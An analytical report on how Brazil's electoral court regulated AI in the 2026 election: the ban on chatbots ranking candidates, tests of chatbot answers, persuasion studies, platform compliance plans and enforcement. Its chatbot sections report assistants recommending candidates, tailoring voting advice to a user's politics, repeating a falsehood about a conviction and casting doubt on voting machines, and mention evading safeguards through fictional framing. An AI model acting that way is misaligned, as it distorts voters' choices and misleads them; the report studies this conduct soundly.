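The resolution does not settle whether every form of ranking is banned. *Boca de IA* (2026), a series of tests by ITS Rio, a technology institute in Rio de Janeiro, found the four verbs in the first prohibition unclear and treated every form of ranking as banned, whatever the criterion. In May ITS Rio noted that there was still no settled case law. Training material from the TSE repeats the resolution's prohibitions almost word for word. According to OpenAI's summary of the July order, providers had to describe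 safeguards against opinions, comments, favourable content and voting advice. The summary does not mention ranking, which slightly favours a narrower reading of the ban.

### How the chatbots answered

ITS Rio asked seven chatbots the same kinds of question in March, before the rule was published, and again in May. The researchers used a new free account on each service and a new conversation for every question. They asked who was the best candidate for president, for governor in five states, and for dealing with crime, health and the economy. The table shows the share of answers that ranked candidates.

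| Chatbot | March | May |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| Average | 66% | 78% |

Chatbots ranked candidates more often after the court banned the practice, but this does not show that the ban backfired. The May percentages are consistent with 11 relevant answers per chatbot. If so, a single answer changes a chatbot's score by about nine percentage points. Without Meta AI, the average would have fallen. ITS Rio notes that Meta had replaced the chatbot's model in April. The old version had systematically avoided political questions.

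The broad definition also groups very different answers together. When asked in May for the best presidential candidate, Claude declined to recommend one and then described the polls, starting with Lula. Grok, asked about crime, told the user to regard Ronaldo Caiado, a former governor of Goiás, as having the best proven record of reducing violence. Perplexity called Tarcísio de Freitas the strongest name for governor of São Paulo, partly because a prediction market gave him an 82.5% chance of winning. A month earlier, Brazil had banned trading in prediction-market contracts on elections. Grok's answer breaks paragraph 1-C on any reading, while Claude's breaks it only if reporting a poll counts as ranking.

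A fourth round in August extended the test to the governor's race in every state and the Federal District. Chatbots ranked candidates in 90% of cases, according to Terra's *Quem é o melhor candidato?* (2026). That figure is hard to compare with the earlier ones because this round covered a wider set of races.

Journalists got outright recommendations more easily. In April, AFP asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini for the best candidates, and all three ranked them. ChatGPT named Freitas, who had ruled out running, and Romeu Zema, a former governor of Minas Gerais, as the "technically" best options. Lula ranked between second and fifth, and Flávio Bolsonaro ranked last or did not appear. OpenAI replied that it trains ChatGPT not to favour candidates and keeps refining its models. Google said that Gemini's answers respond to users' prompts and do not necessarily reflect the company's views. Neither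 company mentioned in its reply any change made because of the Brazilian rule.

Ekō, an international corporate-accountability group, tested how chatbots respond when given a voter's politics. Between 24 June and 1 July, its researchers put 25 questions to ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Meta AI from each of three invented voter profiles. Diário da Região's *Alucinação eleitoral* (2026) reports that the chatbots mostly recommended voting in line with the profile. Grok suggested Flávio Bolsonaro to the conservative, adding that a vote for Lula made no sense for someone with those views, and suggested Lula to the progressive. Meta AI's answers also included the false claim that Jair Bolsonaro had been neither convicted nor imprisoned. Lopes's *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* (2026) reports that Correio Braziliense ran its own test after Ekō's and found differences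 between the platforms.

The largest test, reported on 23 September in *Ferramentas de IA sugerem candidatos e podem influenciar decisão do eleitor* (Panho, 2026), analysed 1,679 conversations and 18,360 answers from Claude, ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Grok and two Google services, and found that the tools suggested candidates. On the same day, *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral, diz estudo* (Mori, 2026) reported that the research centre InternetLab had found chatbots reinforcing distrust of the electoral system. The two articles may describe the same study. Four days later, *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (The Brazilian Report, 2026) reported that chatbots got most election facts right but still cast doubt on the voting machines, and that the court saw little reason to worry.

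Just before the first round, researchers at the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a Brazilian university, found that chatbots avoided recommending candidates but named Lula before Flávio Bolsonaro in 98.7% of the answers that mentioned both (Caparroz, 2026). Caparroz's article, *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro*, does not treat this as a sign of political preference. The order could have an innocent explanation, such as naming the sitting president first, though alphabetical order would put Flávio first. If "prioritise" in the rule covers the order of names, nearly all of these answers break it.

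The tests used different questions and standards, so they cannot show whether the chatbots improved between April and October. The tests do show that a chatbot can refuse a request in the first sentence of an answer and still comply with it later in the same answer.

### How far a chatbot can move a vote

The strongest evidence that chatbots can sway voters comes from experiments in which researchers instructed the chatbots to persuade people. In December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* on chatbot conversations with about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the candidate being promoted moved by about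 10 points. Campaign advertisements typically have much smaller effects.

A 2024 experiment by Yujin Potter and colleagues came closer to ordinary use, in which assistants are not instructed to campaign for anyone. In the experiment, 935 registered American voters discussed the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump with one of three AI models for five exchanges. The researchers did not ask the models to favour either candidate, but Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. A shift of that size across many voters could decide a race as close as Brazil's.

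However, the shift would have to go the same way for most users, and there is reason to doubt that it would. A study of 21 models, published in *Scientific Reports* in May, placed 20 of them left of centre when they had no information about the user, according to Agência FAPESP. When the researchers supplied the user's political position, every model's answers moved towards it, some much more than others. A chatbot that behaves like this is more likely to confirm a voter's existing choice than to change it. Grok's answers to Ekō's conservative and progressive profiles fit that pattern.

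The persuasion research also suggests that recommendations are not the main danger. In experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults, published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots persuaded people largely by making many factual claims. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A chatbot could therefore sway a voter with a one-sided comparison of tax plans, without naming a favourite. The ban on indirect favouritism covers such comparisons in principle, but they are far harder to detect than "vote for Zema".

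### The cost of a cautious answer

The safest way for a provider to comply is to refuse almost every question about candidates, as Meta AI did in March. That would deprive voters of a useful source of information. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues estimated that 13% of eligible British voters used chatbots for information relevant to their choice in the week before the 2024 election. In their experiments, talking to a chatbot improved people's political knowledge roughly as much as searching the web did. Brazilians may lose more, because they use chatbots heavily. Tech Policy Press' *Brazil is preparing for its first real AI election* (2026) cites an OpenAI figure of about 140 million ChatGPT messages a day in the country, on all subjects.

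How much voters lose from the ban depends on what they ask. They lose little from a ban on matching them with candidates if chatbots do this badly, and Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) suggests that they do. Before Hungary's 2026 election, Liberties' researchers gave ChatGPT and Gemini sets of beliefs that corresponded to party positions, and neither system provided reliable guidance. A factual comparison of two tax plans is more valuable to voters, and a rule that deters providers from offering one harms them.

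Chatbots can also favour some candidates by leaving others out. In May ITS Rio found that the chatbots rarely mentioned presidential contenders with low poll ratings, such as Samara Martins and Hertz Dias. A chatbot that names only the leading candidates when a voter asks who is running has in effect ranked them above the rest, even if it lists them in random order.

Checking neutrality is difficult for the same reasons. Identical questions can produce different answers, so a judge who looks at one screenshot learns little about how often the fault occurs. ITS Rio sensibly used new accounts to make the chatbots comparable, but this method would miss a model that changes its advice based on the user's politics. OpenAI's test of political bias uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics and penalizes both slanted answers and unjustified refusals, but it does not directly measure whether ChatGPT ranks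 Brazilian candidates. In August, Nascimento (2026) argued in *Cinco testes para chatbots eleitorais em 2026* that there were still no public tests of whether chatbots complied with the rule.

The paragraph also does not set a penalty. Diogo Rais, an electoral lawyer, told AFP that the court could order a daily fine, but no rule sets the amount in advance and the company could challenge it.

Much of the difficulty would go away if the court read "rank" more narrowly, to cover only orderings by merit or suitability. Grok's advice on crime would still be illegal, but chatbots could report a poll with its date and source. The court could also require chatbots to name every registered candidate when a user asks who is running. Judges and outside testers could check both points from the answer alone, without having to decide whether a whole conversation was neutral.

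## The July measures: agreements with platforms and mandatory compliance plans

In July 2026 the TSE signed voluntary agreements with seven technology companies and ordered large providers to file compliance plans explaining how they would meet their duties under Resolution 23.610. Eleven platforms filed plans. The companies set most of their own targets, and the order's deadlines left the court little time to deal with a missing or inadequate plan before the first round on 4 October.

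### What the seven companies agreed to

Correio Braziliense lists the companies as Meta, X, Telegram, LinkedIn, Google Brasil, TikTok's owner ByteDance, and Joyo Tecnologia, which runs the short-video app Kwai. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was not among them. The companies met Nunes Marques on 16 July, and he signed the agreements with X, Google and Kwai on 23 July. The agreements run until 31 December, and either side can end them at any time by written notice.

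The agreements are narrower than the AI rules. They concern disinformation about the electoral process, such as lies about voting machines or the electoral courts, and do not clearly cover a fake endorsement of a candidate.

| | X | Google | Kwai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information for voters | Notices linking to official voting information | Links to official information, a page on search trends and a selection of civic apps | An election page and live broadcasts |
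| Training | Court staff and judges | Court staff and judges, and possibly parties and fact-checkers | Court staff and political parties |
| How the court reports content | By email | Through the court's own alert system | Through the court's own alert system |
| Rules for reviewing a report | X's own | Google's own | Resolution 23.610 |

The last row matters most for illegal AI. Kwai agreed to check whether a deepfake reported by the court breaks the resolution. In its agreement with the TSE (2026), X promised to receive and process reports within 24 hours, but to act on them only under its own policies. A video that breaks the resolution but not X's policies could therefore stay online until a judge orders its removal.

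X and Google also agreed to exchange information with the court about deceptive uses of AI. The TSE (2026) agreement with Kwai does not mention AI. Some of the other promises describe services that already existed. X, for example, listed Community Notes, a feature that lets users add notes to posts to give context. X does not edit these notes.

For its part, the court undertook to name contact people, arrange the training with regional courts and publish the agreements. No money changed hands.

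None of these agreements is enforceable in practice. X's agreement expressly frees the company from liability and penalties if it fails to carry out a promise. Google's agreement has no such clause, but it commits both sides only to "reasonable efforts" and sets no penalty. Meta's agreement for Facebook covers complaint channels and direct messages to voters, according to the TSE's announcement.

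Similar agreements had a poor record in 2022. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil investigations show that big tech companies are breaking electoral court memorandum* reports that NetLab found at least 21 advertisements containing electoral disinformation that Meta had approved for Facebook between 26 June and 31 July of that year. A separate academic report found that Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube still had gaps in how they checked content, despite signing agreements. Twenty-one advertisements is a tiny number for Facebook and therefore weak evidence of how well the agreements worked overall, but it shows that a company could sign one and still approve the kind of paid content it was supposed to curb.

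The main benefit of the agreements is probably speed. They let court staff report a post directly without waiting for a lawsuit, which is valuable in the last days before a vote. But the court cannot compel a company to act on those reports without a judicial order.

### Guidance and an advisory council

On 3 August Nunes Marques signed a cooperation agreement on good practice in AI with the Attorney General's Office (Advocacia-Geral da União, AGU) (TSE, 2026). The agreement provides for a guide to using AI in the elections. The AGU was a slightly awkward partner because it is the legal office of the federal government, whose head, Lula, was running for re-election. This matters little as long as the guide only explains the court's existing rules.

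A day later Nunes Marques created an advisory council on information integrity, with ten unpaid members whom he would appoint. The TSE order reserves one seat for a specialist in technology and AI, and others for experts in fields such as public health, diplomacy, public budgets and organised crime. The council can study the misuse of AI, issue opinions and recommend measures, but its opinions and recommendations are not binding.

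The order left the council's members to be chosen later and set a preference for monthly meetings from August to December. On that schedule, the council could hold only two ordinary meetings before the first round. It is unclear whom Nunes Marques appointed or what they advised.

### Who has to file a compliance plan

The July order, which gives effect to article 125-B of Resolution 23.610, covers three kinds of provider:

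- services that let people publish, share, find or promote political content made by others
- messaging services with public channels or open groups
- services that let users generate synthetic content with AI

A provider has to file if it has more than five million monthly active users in Brazil. The TSE counts all the services in a corporate group together, so a chatbot with 200,000 Brazilian users is covered if its owner also runs a social network with 20 million. The order contains no method for counting users.

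The exemptions cover email used for private correspondence, services mainly for closed video or voice meetings, non-profit encyclopaedias, scientific archives and platforms for sharing open-source software. News sites and streaming services are also exempt if they mainly offer content that an editor controls or that they license from its owners. An exempt company must still obey the election rules themselves.

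The threshold depends on reach, which is a poor measure of risk for AI tools. A voice-cloning app with a million users could produce many of the campaign's most convincing fakes, which would then spread on other companies' platforms. The TSE can ask a smaller provider like this one for a simplified plan if the provider significantly affects the election. It is unclear whether the court did so in 2026.

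### Deadline, result and path

For each measure, a plan must give a deadline, an expected result and a path to that result. For example, a video platform might decide to detect AI videos that users have not labelled. It could promise that 80% of the AI videos in a weekly sample will have a label by 15 September, with an intermediate target of 60% by the end of August. Under the order, it could not give "complying with the labelling rule" as its expected result, because that only repeats the duty.

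If a result cannot be expressed as a number, the company may describe it in words but must explain how it will judge success. If the necessary data will not exist until the campaign is under way, the company can instead promise to collect them and state how and how often. For court orders, the company states in the plan what share it aims to carry out properly, because each order already sets its own deadline.

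The order lets companies choose which technology to use. The expected results are not fixed quotas for removing content, or guarantees of outcomes that depend on factors outside a company's reasonable control. But a company must give enough detail for the TSE to check its claims, and general promises or its own statement that it has complied are not enough.

Compliance plans are a form of co-regulation, in which the state sets the duties and companies decide how to meet them. IDP discussed them as co-regulation in February, before the court adopted article 125-B. Artigo 19 counted the plans among the improvements in the March resolution.

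### What the public can see

The order requires companies to disclose their procedures but protects commercial secrets by dividing each plan into two layers (Macia, 2026, *TSE impõe regras a Big Techs para plano de conformidade eleitoral*).

The public layer explains what each measure does, which duty it serves and its overall result. The restricted layer holds technical evidence such as detection thresholds, test methods, activity records and detailed data. Only designated TSE staff may read it, and the court must log their access. A company cannot hide a whole measure in the restricted layer. For example, voters should be able to read roughly how a system for labeling AI videos works and how often it succeeds, but not the score at which it flags a video.

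A company may also refuse to give the court a piece of information at all. It has to identify exactly what it is withholding and rely on one of three grounds:

- The information is a trade or industrial secret.
- A foreign law forbids the company to disclose it.
- Nobody can feasibly express the information in words or documents.

The last ground is especially useful to AI companies. If the court asks why a chatbot favoured one candidate, the company could answer that the cause lies in billions of numerical values that cannot be explained in a document. That may well be true, but the company could still provide the instructions it gave the chatbot and its test results, so this ground should not excuse it from answering more practical questions.

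The TSE's president decides whether to accept a company's refusal to provide information. If he accepts it, the company is treated as compliant on that point. If he rejects it, the court publicly records a partial breach, naming the missing item and the company's reason. Under the order, this does not create a presumption that the company broke any other duty. The court also does not automatically obtain the information by rejecting a refusal, so a company that values secrecy more than its reputation may prefer to accept the public record.

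The president can respond with a technical audit. The order calls the audits independent, which presumably means independent of the company, since the TSE conducts them itself. They may not extend to other companies' data. The order sets a minimum time for answering written questions but no timetable for an audit. It is unclear whether the court audited any company before the vote.

### Plans for AI systems and for the 72-hour ban

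Article 15 of the July order requires AI companies to describe their safeguards against political recommendations, sexual images of candidates and advertising that amounts to political violence against women. They must also explain how they label synthetic content in ordinary posts and how they stop users from bypassing the safeguards, for example by asking a chatbot to write a scene in which a character decides how to vote.

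Article 15 of the order is narrower than the March resolution in two ways. The resolution bans sexual images of candidates even if they consent, while the order calls only for safeguards against images made without consent. The order also omits the resolution's ban on ranking candidates. A presidential order cannot repeal a rule that the full court adopted, so both bans remain. A company that designed its safeguards only to satisfy article 15 might therefore still break the resolution.

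Companies must also state whether and how often they test the safeguards before and during the election period. Article 15 keeps the specific results in the restricted layer and out of the final report. This makes sense for tricks that got past the safeguards, since publishing them would help other people use them, but there is much less reason to hide a failure rate. If a company finds that its chatbot recommends a candidate in 12 of 100 attempts, it can publish that number without revealing how to reproduce the failures.

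For the 72-hour ban, article 16 requires an automatic mechanism and a backup. The plan has to show which parts of the service the mechanism covers and how the company will prevent differences in location or system clocks from creating accidental exceptions, a practical concern in a country with four time zones. The backup plan names the people responsible and the maximum time they have to impose the restrictions by hand.

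Article 16 does not state the hour at which the restrictions begin, and the resolution is also unclear on this. Every platform needed a start time for its automatic system, and the court could have set one in Article 16. Because it did not, each company had to choose its own.

The order treats advertisers' declarations of AI use more strictly than the resolution does, because companies must explain in their plans how they verify the declarations and attach them to the advertisements' records. Another article concerns companies' ability to control especially serious content that spreads quickly on the voting weekends, when a normal review might take too long.

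### The timetable and a missed deadline

The court published the order on 30 July and required the plans by 16 August, the day campaign advertising began. Companies must then tell the court within 48 hours about any change that substantially affects their plans, and within three days about any extraordinary risk to the election. Final reports are due on 19 December, almost eight weeks after the runoff.

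A company that misses the August deadline gets a notice giving it five working days to file. If a chatbot company with eight million Brazilian users, for example, ignores both the deadline and the notice, the court can ask it directly for the information the plan should have contained. The company then has at least ten working days to answer and can get up to five more if the request is especially complex.

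The table assumes that the court sends the notice on Monday 17 August, that each period starts on the next working day and that Independence Day, 7 September, does not count. The court could ask for the data immediately or wait for the five days to end.

| Step | Court asks immediately | Court waits |
|---|---|---|
| Last day to file after the notice | 24 August | 24 August |
| Court asks for the data | 17 August | 25 August |
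| Answer due | 31 August | 9 September |
| Days left before the first round | 34 | 25 |
| Answer due with the extension | 8 September | 16 September |
| Days left before the first round | 26 | 18 |

These dates assume that the company eventually gives an adequate answer. If its answer on 16 September is plainly inadequate, the court can record another breach and repeat the request the next day. The new answer would be due on 1 October, the day the 72-hour ban began in the court's calendar. Another extension would move the deadline past the vote.

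The schedule therefore works for a slow but cooperative company, while giving the court little leverage over one prepared to use every available day. A judge can still order the company to stop an illegal practice in the meantime, but would have to do so without the information the plan was meant to provide.

### Consequences for companies that do not file

Under the order, if a company does not submit a plan, the TSE publishes the company's name on the court's website, places it under direct supervision and bars it from the accreditation and registration connected with paid political content. Direct supervision mainly means that the court can demand the information in the plan piece by piece.

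Losing accreditation is the strongest sanction, at least for a company that earns money from political advertising. It would have much less effect on other companies. X bans political advertisements in Brazil, so it would lose no permitted political business, and neither would a chatbot company without political advertising.

The order gives companies like X, which ban paid political posts, a different reason to file a compliance plan. If a judge finds that such a post ran despite the ban, the company becomes subject to the rules for platforms that sell political advertising, unless it filed a plan documenting the steps it had taken to prevent the sale.

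A company that files its plan by 16 August gets provisional accreditation before the court has judged the plan, while one that files later must wait for approval, even if its plan is better. This encourages companies to file on time, which the court needed in such a short campaign, but a weak plan could protect a company's advertising business through the first round.

The order also contradicts itself about when direct supervision ends if a plan is late. One paragraph ends it when the court receives the plan, and the next continues it until the court finishes its review. A judge would probably follow the second paragraph because it deals more specifically with plans under review.

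If the court eventually finds a plan unfit, the president has to revoke the accreditation. Approval does not protect a company from liability for breaking election law. Parties, coalitions and candidates can also go to court over breaches of the order.

### The plans that companies filed

Companies had begun to present their measures before the deadline. On 3 August, InfoMoney's *Big techs apresentam medidas para combater fake news* (2026) described them as acting under pressure from the TSE. A month later, *Planos de big techs ao TSE citam rótulos para IA* (Mendes, 2026) reported that eleven platforms had filed plans that included AI labels and ways to avoid recommending how to vote. It is unclear whether any provider above the threshold failed to file.

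The public versions of the plans differ in scope. Google's plan covers YouTube, Google Search and its Gemini chatbot, while Telegram's covers only the app's public communication functions. Kwai (2026) also published a version of its plan. The plans from OpenAI and X are the clearest examples of how a company can limit what it promises.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI filed its plan on the last day and also posted it on its own website. The public version has more than 70 pages, over a third of which deal with the safeguards for AI systems. Some details are redacted, including the contact channel that OpenAI set up for the court.

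The plan applies the safeguards in article 15 to ChatGPT's own answers, voice conversations and images. For web search, it allows for a distinction between third-party pages that ChatGPT retrieves and answers it generates. The plan treats apps that other companies connect to ChatGPT differently. OpenAI says it does not control those apps, cannot ensure that they comply and cannot be held responsible for how third parties use them.

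Suppose a party offered an app inside ChatGPT that matched voters with its candidate. OpenAI's argument is reasonable if the app displays only text written by the party. It is weaker if ChatGPT rewrites that text as advice, because OpenAI's own model then produces the recommendation. In its plan, OpenAI accepts that its safeguards apply to what ChatGPT generates, so the dispute would be over which output belongs to the app and which to ChatGPT.

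OpenAI takes a similar position on ChatGPT Sites, a tool for creating and publishing websites, which it launched in Brazil in July as a test version. It compares itself to a web host and says the person running each site is responsible for moderating it. It also argues that ChatGPT's sharing features are too limited to make it a social network, so the order's rules on proactive moderation and coordinated fake accounts should not apply to those features.

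The company does not promise perfect compliance. It says in its plan that the same question can produce different answers and that no current safeguard eliminates every error. This is consistent with the July order, which requires diligence rather than guaranteed results, but harder to reconcile with the March resolution, which simply forbids chatbots to recommend candidates.

#### X and Grok

X Brasil's plan covers the social network X and the chatbot Grok. X Brasil, a local subsidiary, states that it has no technical or legal means to intervene in either service. The American company X Corp. operates the network for Brazilian users, and SpaceXAI develops Grok. X Brasil promises to coordinate with both companies.

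Under this arrangement, X Brasil cannot carry out its promises alone. If the court wanted a change to Grok's answers, X Brasil could only pass the request on. OpenAI's American operating company, by contrast, filed its plan in its own name.

X identified twelve risks to the election and rated each before and after accounting for its own safeguards. It initially rated only two as high: intimidation that keeps people out of politics, and synthetic media, including deepfakes. Both fell to low once X accounted for its policies, labels, Community Notes and other controls. X also listed the risk of excessive or politically motivated government requests and rated it negligible after safeguards.

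X assigned these ratings itself, and under the order the court cannot accept a company's word as proof. Deepfakes with millions of views have been reported, though not all of them on X, and they are a reason to ask for the evidence behind a "low" rating.

Some of X's targets are also hard to reconcile with the order. X listed the expected result of its risk assessment as an assessment with a risk matrix and measurable indicators, which comes close to repeating the duty. It also planned to phase in its special election controls and have them all fully working by 4 October, which was voting day, seven weeks after the campaign began and three days after the 72-hour ban started. Naming that date could meet the requirement to set a deadline, but the full set of controls would come too late to protect most of the campaign.

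#### The court's assessment

The court's president can ask companies to clarify or correct their plans, and they have at least ten working days to reply. X's 4 October target justified such a request. If the court had asked on 3 September, the day Mendes's article appeared, X could have taken until 18 September to reply, 16 days before the vote.

It is unclear whether the court made any such requests or declared any plan fit or unfit. Eleven platforms met the formal duty by filing plans, but without an assessment, the filings do not show whether their safeguards worked.

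### Whether plans without removal quotas can change conduct

The court was right not to set removal quotas. A platform that had promised to delete 10,000 deepfakes would have had a reason to count labelled cartoons toward the total, even though the September ruling excluded most cartoons from the deepfake ban. A low number of removals could also mean either that the platform missed most fakes or that it hosted few.

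The order requires some better indicators. Plans must address how often a platform wrongly flags lawful content and how often identical material returns after removal, and the final reports must include total moderation actions by category. None of these figures measures how much illegal AI content a platform missed. Measuring that would require someone to check a sample of the posts left online.

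Because companies choose their own targets, they can pick ones they expect to meet, and their results are hard to compare. If one platform reports the share of AI videos it labelled and another reports how many searches for fakes it ran, a voter cannot tell which did better. The order is meant to produce final reports that people can compare, even between elections, but it sets few common measures for AI.

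A written plan can still influence a company. Its staff have to decide in advance who will enforce the 72-hour ban and what to do if the automatic system fails, decisions they might otherwise put off until something goes wrong. Journalists and opposing lawyers can also check whether the company keeps its promises. If X commits to "Made with AI" labels and a researcher finds hundreds of unlabelled fakes, X has to explain the discrepancy.

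Evidence from the campaign does not show how much the plans achieved. Most of the AI content that Lupa counted during the campaign had no label, so many unlabelled items circulated after companies had filed their plans. But there is no comparable count from before the plans, and campaigns are also responsible for labelling. The chatbot tests cannot show whether answers improved after companies filed, and any improvement could have come from the plans, the resolution itself or ordinary model updates.

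The court could have made the plans more useful by requiring every chatbot company to run the same set of election questions each week and publish the share of answers that recommended a candidate. ITS Rio ran similar tests with free accounts, so the cost would be small for a company with millions of users. Companies could still choose how to stop their chatbots from recommending candidates, and the published results would show voters whether they had succeeded.

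### Time, cost and secrecy

Companies' best ground for complaint about the order is its short deadline. They had known since March that they would have to file plans, but they received the detailed requirements only on 30 July. That left 17 days, 11 of them full working days, to collect information from engineers, lawyers and moderators, often in other countries. A rushed plan is more likely to describe existing policies than to introduce new safeguards.

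The delay also weakened the court's position, because if it had issued the order in April, it could have reviewed the plans in June and required corrections before the party conventions. The court changed presidents during those months, which may explain part of the delay, though the March resolution had not tied the order to a particular president.

The cost objection is weaker for the largest companies, which can afford the extra work the new format requires. They already assess similar risks in other countries, and some had reported to the TSE before. Meta (2024) published its planned measures on 15 August of that election year and a review of their effects on 3 December, as the earlier rules required.

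A company with just over five million users has a better case, because it may have to cover most of the same duties as Google with a much smaller staff. The order lets smaller companies give less detail and skip duties that do not apply to their services, but they must justify each omission. Only companies below the threshold can use the simplified plan. Extending it to medium-sized companies with low-risk services would have reduced their burden without exempting the largest platforms.

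It is reasonable to keep details of a safeguard secret while it is in use, because somebody who knows the exact score at which a detector flags a fake can edit a video until it scores just below that threshold. The restricted layer addresses this concern while still letting the court inspect the system. The additional right to withhold information from the court itself is harder to defend, since designated staff already have to keep the material confidential.

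Secrecy does not justify withholding overall failure rates from the public after the election. Conectas reported in July that researchers wanted permanent transparency and accountability arrangements that included AI platforms. Article 125-B remains in the standing rules, but the July order was written for the 2026 elections. The court can therefore require published test results in its next order without waiting for Congress.

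## Removal, proof and penalties: how the rules were enforced

When a complaint about illegal AI in a Brazilian campaign succeeds, the judge usually orders the content taken down. The judge can also impose a fine of R$5,000 to R$30,000 for a deepfake or a harmful falsehood. Removing a candidate from the ballot or from office requires a separate, much slower lawsuit. In 2026 the two campaigns in the presidential runoff filed 999 suits at the TSE on all subjects. It is unclear how many concerned AI, or what share of the AI complaints the court upheld.

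### Who can complain and how fast a court rules

Article 96 of the election law lets parties, coalitions and candidates file complaints about campaign advertising, and the courts also accept them from electoral prosecutors. A voter who finds a deepfake cannot sue over it, but can report it to a prosecutor or an electoral court. A judge may then order its removal under the police power over advertising. But the TSE's Precedent 18 bars judges from opening a case on their own initiative to impose a fine.

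The TSE hears complaints about the presidential race, regional courts hear those about races for governor, senator and deputy, and local judges hear those about races for mayor and councillor.

The deadlines allow a week for a case, including an appeal. The accused has 48 hours to answer a complaint, and the judge then has 24 hours to decide. The loser has 24 hours to appeal, the other side has 24 hours to reply, and the full court should rule within another 48. Difficult cases take longer. The TSE ruled on the PL's convention video more than five weeks after the party had shown it.

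Even the official timetable can be too slow. If a candidate complained at noon on Thursday 1 October, three days before the first round, the judge's decision could come at noon on Sunday, four hours after the polls opened. Campaigns therefore ask for an interim order, which a judge can grant before the other side has answered. The order must identify the post by its exact address and normally gives the platform at least 24 hours to remove it, although the judge can shorten this in exceptional circumstances.

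Since 2024 the TSE has had a centre against disinformation, CIEDDE, which brings court staff together with prosecutors, the federal police, the bar association and the main platforms. Correio Braziliense (2026) reported in a July interview that the centre exists to speed up the sorting and removal of fraudulent content.

Another aid is a public collection of the court's rulings on disinformation, which the TSE (2026) promoted in July. Judges must consult it before using their police power against falsehoods about voting machines or the electoral courts. They do not have to consult it for fake endorsements of candidates, so two judges can more easily rule differently on the same clip.

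### When a platform must act without a court order

Under article 9-E of Resolution 23.610, a provider that does not immediately take down certain kinds of content during the election period shares liability with the person who posted it. Since 2024, these kinds have included AI content without the required label. The TSE's March resolution added AI content that breaks any of the court's bans, such as a deepfake or a new AI cartoon of a candidate posted on the eve of the vote.

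The March resolution also added a rule on copies of content that an electoral judge has already ordered removed. If a judge orders Instagram to remove a recording in a candidate's cloned voice, Instagram must also remove other users' copies once it learns of the decision, including "substantially equivalent" ones, without a new order for each. The judge can have other platforms notified so that they can act before copies spread there.

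The rule on copies spares a campaign from filing hundreds of separate complaints about the same fake. Its weak point is the phrase "substantially equivalent", because software can recognise an identical file but may not distinguish a supporter's repost from a news report about the recording. Article 9-E nevertheless gives platforms a financial motive to install the kind of automatic blocking that André Mendonça refused to order in the Lindbergh Farias case.

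For copies, the duty begins when the provider learns of the court's decision. For other illegal AI content, the article does not specify a starting point, and read literally, it would make a platform liable for a fake that nobody had reported. A better reading would be that the duty begins when the platform knows about the content. The March resolution gives this reading some support because it requires platforms to offer candidates and parties a dedicated way to report breaches, and a report leaves a dated record.

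The statute is more protective of platforms. Under article 57-B of the election law, a provider that sells boosting is liable for damage from boosted content only if it disobeys a specific court order. Article 28 of the resolution repeats this rule. In March the TSE made four exceptions to it:

- false or technically unproven claims that discredit the voting system
- incitement of crimes against the democratic state
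- posts that encourage a break with the constitutional order
- political violence against women

AI content is not among the exceptions. A platform sued over a boosted deepfake could therefore cite article 28, while the complainant could cite article 9-E. In its March review, Artigo 19 raised the question of whether the resolution is internally coherent and consistent with the Supreme Court's position on platforms.

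### The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on platforms

Brazil's general internet law of 2014, the Marco Civil, made platforms liable for users' posts only if they disobeyed a court order, with a few exceptions. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held that this rule protected users too little and was partly unconstitutional. Since then, a platform can be liable for most unlawful content if it ignores a private notice, but a court order is still necessary for offences against someone's honour. The Supreme Court also presumes that platforms are liable for unlawful paid advertisements and for unlawful content spread by networks of bots.

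The ruling treats copies much as the TSE does. Once a court has found a post offensive, social networks must remove identical copies when notified, without another judgment. The TSE's rule is broader because it also covers equivalent content.

The 2025 ruling does not settle the conflict over boosted deepfakes, because it makes an exception for election law and the TSE's rules. The TSE can argue that this exception preserved article 9-E, while a platform can argue that it also preserved article 57-B, which outranks a TSE resolution. The platform has the better textual argument for boosted content. The TSE has a stronger case for unpaid posts because article 57-B concerns only boosting, although another article of the election law also links a platform's penalties to a decision by the electoral courts.

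### Shifting the burden of proof

Normally the person who files a complaint has to prove it. With synthetic content this can be nearly impossible, because the maker has the original files while the complainant has only a copy from social media. Article 9-I therefore allows a judge to shift the burden of proof to the accused when the manipulation is so technically difficult to prove that it would be excessive to require the complainant to do so. The judge has to give reasons for shifting the burden.

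The accused must then prove that the content is lawful, explain how and at what stages of production AI was used, and show that the information is true. A campaign that commissioned a video can usually do this because it has the files, script and invoices, but a supporter who received the video from a friend cannot. Requiring proof of truth also makes little sense for satire, which is one reason a judge should use the power sparingly.

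#### A disputed recording

Suppose a blogger posts a 40-second recording in which a candidate for governor seems to promise public contracts to a donor. The candidate says somebody cloned her voice, but the blogger says one of her aides recorded her at a private dinner.

The candidate goes to the regional court with her diary for that evening, genuine recordings of her voice and a report from an expert she hired. The blogger has only a file he received through WhatsApp, which compresses audio, removing some of the traces an expert would look for.

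If the judge leaves the burden of proof with the candidate, she could lose even though the recording is fake. Shifting the burden to the blogger could make him lose over a real recording, because he may be able to prove its origin only by naming the aide. Brazil's Constitution protects journalists' sources, but a judge who accepted the blogger's silence about his source as a defence would make the shift pointless. A dishonest politician could exploit the shift by claiming that a genuine recording was made with AI and leaving the blogger to prove otherwise.

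A fair judge could require the blogger to prove only facts he can know, such as when he received the file and whether he edited it. The judge could also suspend the post during the case but refuse to fine him unless other evidence shows the recording is fake. Article 9-I allows this caution but does not require it.

#### How reliably people and software detect fakes

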